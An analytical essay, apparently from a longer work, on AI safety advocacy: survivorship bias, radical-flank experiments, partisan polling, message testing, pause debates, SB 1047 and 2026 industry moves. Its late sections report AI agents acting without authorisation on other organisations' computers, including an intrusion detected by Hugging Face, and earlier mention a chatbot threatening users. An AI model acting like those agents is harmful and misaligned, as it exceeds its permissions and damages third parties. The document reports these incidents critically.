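AI safety's founders also wrote for the public before they had much technical work to show, and some of them scorned mainstream AI research. The Future of Life Institute was more conciliatory, keeping journalists out of its 2015 conference. Its organisers had a further advantage over the cryonicists, because AI researchers could see their own systems improving each year.

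Two failures are too few to support a rule. History books also neglect movements that vanished, as Yudkowsky warned, and they are more likely to include a movement that failed noisily than one that failed quietly. Suppose that 100 young fields seek publicity and 100 avoid it, and that 20 in each group succeed. If historians cover all the successes, half of the noisy failures and a tenth of the quiet ones, their books will contain 20 successes and 40 failures among the fields that sought publicity, and 20 successes and 8 failures among those that avoided it.

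| | Successes | Recorded failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought publicity | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Avoided publicity | 20 | 8 | 71% |

In this example, publicity has no effect on a field's chance of success, but a reader of these books would conclude that it halves that chance. Historians could also create the opposite bias, making publicity look more helpful than it is, if they mainly wrote about large popular campaigns that won.

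### Radical flanks

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who sees what. Several have tested the radical flank effect, in which more extreme groups change the level of support for moderate groups with the same cause.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant first read about a group whose aims and tactics were each either moderate or radical. In the animal-rights experiment, activists with moderate tactics marched peacefully, while those with radical tactics blocked offices and poured animals' blood and entrails over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a different, moderate group.

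Radical tactics slightly increased support for moderate groups in both experiments. In the animal-rights experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.01 among people who had read about peaceful activists and 5.25 among those who had read about radical ones. In the climate experiment, which used a longer scale, the averages were 69.3 and 73.2. Both gains are about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The radical animal-rights group lost much more support than the moderates gained, falling from 3.94 to 2.99.

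Radical aims did not help the moderates in the same way. A group that wanted to end all human use of animals had much less support than one that wanted better farms, but its demands made little difference to support for the more moderate group. If AI is similar, an organisation that marches peacefully for a permanent ban will neither make its moderate allies look reasonable by contrast nor harm them much.

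Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. Outside an experiment, opponents can tell the public that the moderates and radicals are the same movement. AI campaigners have already faced a similar problem. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat by an activist linked to the group Stop AI, PauseAI also felt it necessary to condemn violence.

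Other experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people in Britain an article about a campaign for sustainable university catering, and 455 Americans one about a campaign against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. Willer and Feinberg had earlier helped run six experiments on extreme protest. Protests that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive made them identify less with the cause, which the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes as an "activist's dilemma". Disruption may therefore help a moderate group in the same movement while reducing support for the people who carry it out.

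### Lessons for AI protest

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has tried to apply such research to AI. In a 2025 report it criticised AI safety advocacy for relying on insiders and being cut off from the public. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote it, told Transformer that a radical flank could raise a subject's profile or, especially if people turned violent, damage the whole movement. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the protests and the group said they had failed, but the Lab credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes.

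The Lab's strongest evidence comes from a survey of 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the protest, and a United Nations climate conference began that week, so the protest may not explain the whole change.

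The Lab is close to the movements it studies. According to *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, a funding proposal on Manifund, its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, another disruptive climate group, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. The Lab's director says in the proposal that virtually nobody has done experiments on how to mobilise people about AI. The Lab planned to test eight versions of a survey on about 1,600 people. With 200 people or fewer seeing each version, the experiment would probably miss an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

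Nobody has yet measured what AI protests do to public support for regulation. The protests may have been too small to affect national opinion. The largest in Britain, in early 2026, had about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Campaigners there spoke about extinction, art, jobs and data centres. Waging Nonviolence (2025), which published an article by the Lab, describes earlier resistance to AI as scattered and local.

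Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks joining these groups would be a mistake. He argued in September 2025 that a mass movement would probably adopt crude or unworkable demands and risk associating serious organisations with people who seem like cranks. Rogers replied that technical experts underestimate the public, but she took the danger of polarisation more seriously.

### How an issue becomes partisan

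American environmentalism is the example that worries AI campaigners most. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, compared opinion polls in a 2024 report and concluded that environmentalism in the United States was unusually partisan compared with other issues, other countries and the country's own past, and that this had not been inevitable. In Gallup's surveys, 78% of both Republicans and Democrats called themselves environmentalists in 1991. By 2016, only 27% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats did.

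The environmental movement won many of its most important laws before the issue divided the parties. Muehlhauser notes that the share of Americans who named pollution as one of the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, signed a major clean-air law in 1990. Environmental groups came to depend heavily on Democrats only later, while conservative think tanks and fossil-fuel companies campaigned against limits on carbon dioxide. Early organising therefore didn't stop the movement from winning bipartisan support, though it didn't preserve that support for long.

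AI is at an earlier stage. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

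The seven-point gap in 2026 is half the size of the 2021 gap and in the opposite direction. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but it has changed little among moderates in both parties.

Campaigners probably did not cause most of this change in opinion. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, Donald Trump cancelled it in January 2025, and AI executives then became prominent supporters of Trump's policies. Strong partisans had plenty of signals from their own leaders, whereas few voters had heard of PauseAI. Still, Pew's surveys show when opinion changed but do not establish the cause.

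Republicans and Democrats are less divided over regulating AI than general worry about the technology might suggest. In October 2026, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats among likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to companies, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Similarly, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political ideology made no clear difference to support for regulation in seven countries, though people who thought AI was risky, or knew more about it, were more likely to favour regulation. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become strongly polarising. They found that people knew little about the technology and were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs.

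Neither American party has a clear lead with voters on AI yet. In mid-September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for the Democrats. These conflicting results suggest that many voters have no settled opinion, which leaves campaigners some time to find allies in both parties.

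### Which messages raise support

The most direct comparison of messages comes from people who work in advocacy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction came last.

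Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine rapid growth or a danger with no connection to their own lives. But their method only ranked 18 messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message could still have increased support for regulation. They also didn't check whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician. Their focus groups revealed a problem with the winning theme, job loss, because people worried about it but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

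Negative messages about a technology can change which policies people support, at least for a short time. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found that unfavourable information raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. The effect was similar whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist. This is some evidence against the fear that criticising a technology immediately drives people to defend it. But participants did not see the industry's replies, which they would see in a real campaign.

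Events since Trippenbach's test may also have made the more extreme dangers easier to imagine. In summer 2026 AI companies disclosed that their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that about eight in ten Americans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about the same share as for protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Agreeing with a pollster takes much less effort than joining a campaign, so these figures do not show whether warnings about control would now mobilise people better than warnings about jobs.

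Supporters of faster development have an effective message too. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion shifted once the question said that another country was working on them. In a Politico poll described in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Campaigners who convince people that AI is dangerous will therefore still have to persuade many of them that slowing down would not give China the lead.

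## The turn to public campaigning, 2022 to 2024

Fear of losing a race also kept people in AI safety from campaigning. In 2022 many of them thought that nobody could slow AI down, and that anyone who tried would make enemies of the researchers building it, who were often their friends. In an August 2022 article, also released as audio (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI to a world where oil executives and environmental campaigners went to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". Two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to advance AI.

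Alexander considered whether safety advocates should treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies, and found several reasons not to. He thought a campaign would mostly slow American companies, and the careful ones more than the reckless. Getting the whole world to agree seemed extremely hard. Friendship with AI researchers also helped keep safety on the companies' agenda.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters and politicians like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Yudkowsky thought even success would achieve little. He wrote that year that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

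### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had earlier studied Szilard's secrecy for MIRI, answered these arguments in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She found it odd that people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence thought that persuading others not to build a dangerous one was too ambitious. She was not sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the idea.

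"Slowing down" could mean doing less AI research overall, shifting from dangerous research to other kinds, or halting some kinds until developers had good reason to think them safe. Grace's suggestions ranged from talking to funders to limiting the supply of chips. She also revived a version of Szilard's scheme, in which a journal would check a result and announce that it existed without printing the details.

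She argued that restraint is common. Countries with very different cultures have mostly held back from human cloning without a treaty. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Readers of the essay pointed out that governments had found it easier to slow modified crops and nuclear power than fossil fuels, because economies already depended on fossil fuels. In late 2022 economies did not yet depend much on AI, but companies were about to build it into everything they could.

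Grace also thought that people could coordinate without a world government, just as almost nobody eats sand because almost nobody would gain by it. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop them. One reader raised an objection that is hard to answer. Developers decide whether to build a system slightly better than the last one, which usually benefits them, and nobody knows which step will be lethal. If 99 laboratories stop and one believes that the next step is safe, that laboratory will go ahead.

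Grace used a simple game to answer people who said that AI was an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses ten units and there is nothing left to take. The table shows one player's average result.

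| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by doing whatever the other does, so they can both refrain from building if they trust each other but will both build if they don't.

The answer depends on the chance of catastrophe. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5% to 10%, which in this game would mean an ordinary arms race. But she had made up the payoffs, and the loss from extinction would surely be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If that loss were 100 units, a player whose rival refrains should also refrain at any risk above about 8%. A government therefore can't rely on the game to decide what to do, but the game shows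 that having a rival is not always a reason to race.

In a more detailed model, Grace found a case where one player should put everything into safety research even though the other was racing. Half of the research's safety benefit reached the rival, and a safer victory for the rival was worth more to the first player than a small chance of winning unsafely.

She rejected the idea that asking for caution betrayed AI researchers, arguing that many of them also feared a catastrophe and that none had a right to endanger everyone else. If researchers might retaliate, she thought people should call that a risk of punishment and weigh it accordingly. She also thought plenty of people outside AI safety could do the campaigning.

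Grace expected the public to be easier to convince than the field assumed. She had discussed the danger with many Uber drivers and other strangers, and could not remember ever having trouble. But one reader's friends and family thought the idea was crazy, and another reader warned that support for a policy often collapses once a pollster mentions what it will cost.

Her answer on regulation was less convincing. She expected even ignorant rules to slow AI, since badly written rules usually slow things down. Critics replied that a law might slow the wrong companies, binding those that admitted to building dangerous AI and missing competitors that called the same thing a tool. A limit on expensive training might also push researchers to look for cheaper methods, which would be harder to police.

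Grace thought even a year's delay would be valuable, because safety researchers could use the time and politics might change in the meantime. She noted that people changed their minds about the coronavirus very quickly in February 2020.

Katja Grace's essay came out before the best-known public appeals of 2023, according to Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case*. A reader who had reacted hesitantly to an early draft later guessed that it had been very influential, since many people in the field started trying to slow AI around then. The same reader disliked that campaigners were using arguments about jobs, copyright and disinformation that would also count against much harmless technology. The essay's influence is hard to separate from ChatGPT's because the two appeared within a month of each other.

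### What ChatGPT changed

After ChatGPT's release, campaigners no longer had to ask people to imagine a capable AI, because anyone with a web browser could try one. In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot sent threatening messages to some users, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, which passed a simulated American bar exam. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind these systems, left Google to speak freely about their dangers.

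ChatGPT also attracted builders. Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI in January, and Google rushed out a competing chatbot. Karnofsky had feared that talk of powerful AI would encourage a race. A race had now begun, but ChatGPT had done more to start it than any campaigner's warning.

### Three appeals in the spring of 2023

In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the companies refused. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules for outside experts to oversee. About 30,000 people signed, including the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Ben West's *Debate series*. Elon Musk also signed, the same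 month he registered a new AI company, xAI.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, though he said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Researchers who worked on present harms, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, said the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored exploited workers and biased systems. The first part of the demand needed every laboratory to take part, since any that kept training would gain on the rest. No one had a test that could prove a future system safe, and the developers might have finished the six months still without one. But the letter made slowing AI a respectable subject. That spring the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it, which fits Grace's impression of her drivers.

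Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy by airstrike any large cluster of chips built by a country outside the agreement. Critics accused him of promoting violence. He replied that he meant enforcement by states, as with other treaties. Bostrom had accepted in 2002 that powerful states might have to force holdouts to comply, but few newspaper readers had seen that argument.

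Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. Within two days, reporters asked about it at a White House briefing. The White House did not adopt Yudkowsky's proposal, but the question came surprisingly quickly for someone who had once thought a movement would need decades to become a force in public policy.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The charity left out remedies so that people who disagreed about them could all sign. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the companies that the March letter had asked to stop.

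Signing required little of them, but it made the danger difficult to dismiss as a fantasy of outsiders. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual speech that September. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. At a summit in Britain in November, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm. None of these measures required a company to stop training any model. Governments had other reasons to act on AI that year, and nobody can say how much they would have done without the statement.

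### PauseAI takes to the streets

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He wanted governments to agree to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. That month the group held its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its volunteers organised online, wrote to legislators and held small, legal demonstrations. Before a second international summit in May 2024, they protested in thirteen countries on the same day.

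In the United States, Holly Elmore organised two protests in the autumn of 2023 and ran the American side of PauseAI, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She had a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked at a think tank. On 29 September she and others protested outside Meta's building in San Francisco against the company's release of its model weights. They called this "irreversible proliferation", since nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, also attended. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, the forum user jacobjacob brought the two together to discuss whether such protests were a good idea.

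Many people in AI safety found protest distasteful. A comment on the Elmore and Miles dialogue attributed much of this to bias among people selected for other tastes, but it also raised a practical problem. AI safety had grown out of online forums where people prized careful argument and changing one's mind, and nobody had yet worked out how to combine these habits with the slogans and loyalty a campaign needs.

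### Would a pause backfire?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, held a debate on whether to push for a pause in AI development. *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects the essays.

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thought researchers learn to make AI safe by trying things on real models and correcting what goes wrong. During a pause, they could only study models like GPT-4, which she thought developers already controlled fairly well. She compared this to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and, in her view, produced mostly theory that proved useless or misleading.

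She also expected a sudden catch-up when the pause ended. A realistic pause would not cover chips, which have too many other uses. The computing power that a given sum buys was doubling about every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause developers could train with 16 times as much for the same money. AI might then improve too abruptly for anyone to notice and correct mistakes. This is a serious objection to a long pause that leaves chip research alone, but over the six months that the Future of Life Institute had proposed, the computing power that the same money buys would grow by only about 15%.

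Belrose also worried about who would lead AI development during a pause. She expected some laboratories to continue secretly, using computers in countries that had not joined. The least careful researchers would move to laboratories outside the agreement, perhaps working remotely from home, and governments there would try to get ahead during the pause. A worldwide pause would avoid some of this, but she feared that a body strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Secret development would be hard at first, since large data centres are easy to spot, but would get easier every year as chips improve.

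People friendlier to slowing AI conceded part of her case. One commenter on her essay said that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it, and that a company or country that stopped alone would help the least responsible developers. Another comment was that a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up lasting controls.

Another participant preferred a conditional pause, in which a developer would stop only if tests found that its model had dangerous abilities. This participant opposed public pressure, arguing that it would lead companies to put their effort into looking good. Anthropic adopted a voluntary conditional pause policy the same month. Such a policy requires less of a company than an immediate halt, but it depends on good tests and on the company's willingness to act on the results.

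Elmore argued for organising at once. People in AI safety had put nearly all their effort into advising officials and companies from inside, and she thought they had neglected outside pressure mainly because they were unfamiliar with it. Inside advice and outside pressure could work together, since an adviser has more influence when voters are demanding action. She wanted an indefinite worldwide pause, which she thought suited a public campaign because anyone could understand it. It also put the burden of proof on the companies, which would have to show that their systems were safe before continuing.

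Belrose and Elmore were partly comparing different things. Belrose compared a pause, as governments would probably carry it out, with continued progress in which safety research went fairly well. Elmore started from companies racing with almost no legal restraint. The less someone expects safety research to keep up, the more reason they have to risk a clumsy law. But Elmore's advice on timing does not depend entirely on winning this argument, because a movement takes time to build, and people who wait until a pause is clearly necessary may have no movement to demand it.

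### MIRI turns to politics

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now put public communication and policy before technical research. According to Stewart's summary, it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would learn to control superhuman AI in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt its development. MIRI had admitted in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

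MIRI drew this hope from the events of 2023, when officials and ordinary readers took warnings about extinction more calmly and seriously than it had expected. In December its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. But Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely than any other plan he knew of.

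MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards superhuman AI until people understood it far better. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. It started a small team to work out how such controls could function. The off switch was a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, because officials could prepare to act before they agreed that they had to.

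Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a small team should build a safe AI because movements were slow and a ban needed everyone's consent. He still believed that a single superhuman AI could kill everyone, so a ban still had to stop every builder. But he and MIRI no longer expected a small team to solve the technical problem first, so MIRI adopted the strategy he had once classed as hopeless. The growing cost of training had made that strategy somewhat less hopeless. As long as powerful AI needs so many advanced chips, a few governments that control the supply can restrain many builders who never agreed to stop.

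One member of MIRI's staff disagreed, and thought that it should keep a substantial focus on research and that technical evidence for regulators and company leaders would do more good than philosophical arguments for the public. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would gain no political influence while talking people out of doing research. Others welcomed the decision but wondered whether an organisation that had hired people for their mathematical ability could learn to lobby.

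### The first organised resistance

The quiet policy work of earlier years became public in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked for committees developing AI rules. Critics told Politico that the fellows were drawing attention away from present harms and towards rules that would favour leading companies, some of which had ties to the same donors. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order on AI.

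Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to think, and paying for fellows is legal and common in Washington. The reports were still damaging, because the funders had done little to explain the programme publicly before its critics did. Working quietly had delayed opposition, but it had also made it easier for opponents to portray the effort as a hidden network.

Supporters of faster development were organising as well. Since 2022 some of them had called themselves "effective accelerationists", a joke at the expense of effective altruism. They argued that technological growth is good in itself and that fear of AI would lead to central control. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in which he compared slowing AI to murder, arguing that people would die whom AI could have saved. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five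 days after staff and investors revolted. Because two of the directors who voted to remove him had links to effective altruism, many in Silicon Valley blamed the movement.

Andreessen's partner, Ben Horowitz, announced in December that their firm would give money to politicians who supported its view of technology and oppose those who did not. Biden's order was then six weeks old, and no state had come close to passing a law on catastrophic risks from AI. The investors were reacting partly to the success of AI safety advocates, so this was a case of counter-mobilisation. They also had money in AI companies and would probably have fought any costly regulation, whoever proposed it.

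### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make AI developers guard against catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. The table lists the main parts of the final version.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Models | Those trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modified versions |
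| Harms | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Before training | A written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely |
| Afterwards | Yearly outside audits from 2026, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the state's attorney general, and protection for employees who report dangers |

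Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did the actors' union, more than a hundred employees of AI companies and, late in the process, Musk. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm opposed it. The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng also opposed it because they feared that developers would stop publishing models if the law held them responsible for how other people used those models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill ill-informed.

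The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that programmers could go to jail for failing to predict how someone might misuse their software. Wiener answered that the penalty applied only to people who deliberately lied to the state about their safety plans. In August he removed the criminal penalty anyway, dropped a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it.

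OpenAI's position was awkward because Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. OpenAI now said that such rules should come from the federal government and not from a state, although Congress had no comparable bill near passage. The heads of the leading companies had agreed on the one-sentence statement because it imposed no duties on them, but they disagreed about a bill that did.

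The State Assembly passed the bill by about three to one, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California might have to act without Congress. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and applied strict standards even to the most basic functions.

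The first objection had some force, because reaching a given level of ability costs less every year. But Wiener had limited the bill to expensive models to spare start-ups and universities. A version that covered small models would have met much more opposition, and Newsom did not propose one. He asked a group of experts, including Li, to study the matter, and in the same month he signed more than a dozen narrower AI laws on subjects such as faked election videos. It is impossible to know how much weight he gave his stated reasons and how much he gave the companies, whose taxes help fund the state's budget.

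Supporters of SB 1047 had shown that they could win over the legislature in the industry's home state. They had also learned that support from famous scientists and a large majority of legislators was not enough when the governor could veto the bill and the industry could lobby him. Many concluded that they needed more allies outside AI safety, their own money for elections and a bill that was harder to attack. Wiener returned in 2025 with a bill that relied mostly on requiring companies to disclose their safety plans.

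The companies and investors had won only because of a single veto, and other states could copy the bill. Fighting it state by state in fifty legislatures would be expensive and uncertain. The companies and investors therefore had good reason to want federal pre-emption, as the biologists had in 1977, and to start spending on elections before the next governor had to decide.

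## AI developers ask for a slower pace, 2026

In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development. That makes the year a fair test of their old claim that building the most advanced AI would give them influence over rivals and governments.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of AI ability with safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, it published a third version of the policy without that promise.

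Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that the changes would make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review, and includes an appendix on competitors. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them, because a pause seemed "basically pointless" while everyone else continued, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* put it.

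An Anthropic insider who defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier statement that the company would, if needed, delay development until the safeguards were ready. The critic thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not delaying". Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy, and readers of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over his reaction.

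Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause, so dropping the conditional pause did not violate the policy's wording. But people had wanted the pause because they feared what a company might do under competitive pressure, and Anthropic dropped it because of that pressure.

The policy had already influenced other companies and legislators, however. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one. Legislators also drew on these frameworks for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, laws that Anthropic cannot rewrite as it rewrote its own policy. This influence is probably the best evidence that a leading company can set norms.

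### Unauthorised actions and a pause at OpenAI

From July, several developers disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted without authorisation on other organisations' computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

Outsiders helped discover or reveal some of these cases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible. Google disclosed its cases after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic, however, found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, which no outsider could have done.

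In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Late that month it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI later complained that it had lost ground to competitors because of the training pause, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence").

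### Amodei's three steps

Employees of AI companies had meanwhile signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, linked to it when he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident at Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

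He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

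Anthropic committed only to the first step, which any company can take alone. The second needs nearly every leading developer to agree, because a single one that refuses can pull ahead of the rest. The first step is meant to make the others possible. The outcome of Grace's 2022 game depended on trust, and inspectors inside each company would give its rivals some reason to trust it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

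He also wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Slowing down to study their dangers, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

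Belrose had made a similar argument against a pause in 2023. It is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out the political drawbacks of waiting. Anthropic had just begun to sell Claude in 2023, and by autumn 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had reached the later stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is established and harder to control. Governments could also have used the earlier years to set up the inspections that Amodei now wanted.

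Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thought no industry-wide slowdown was needed.

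### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

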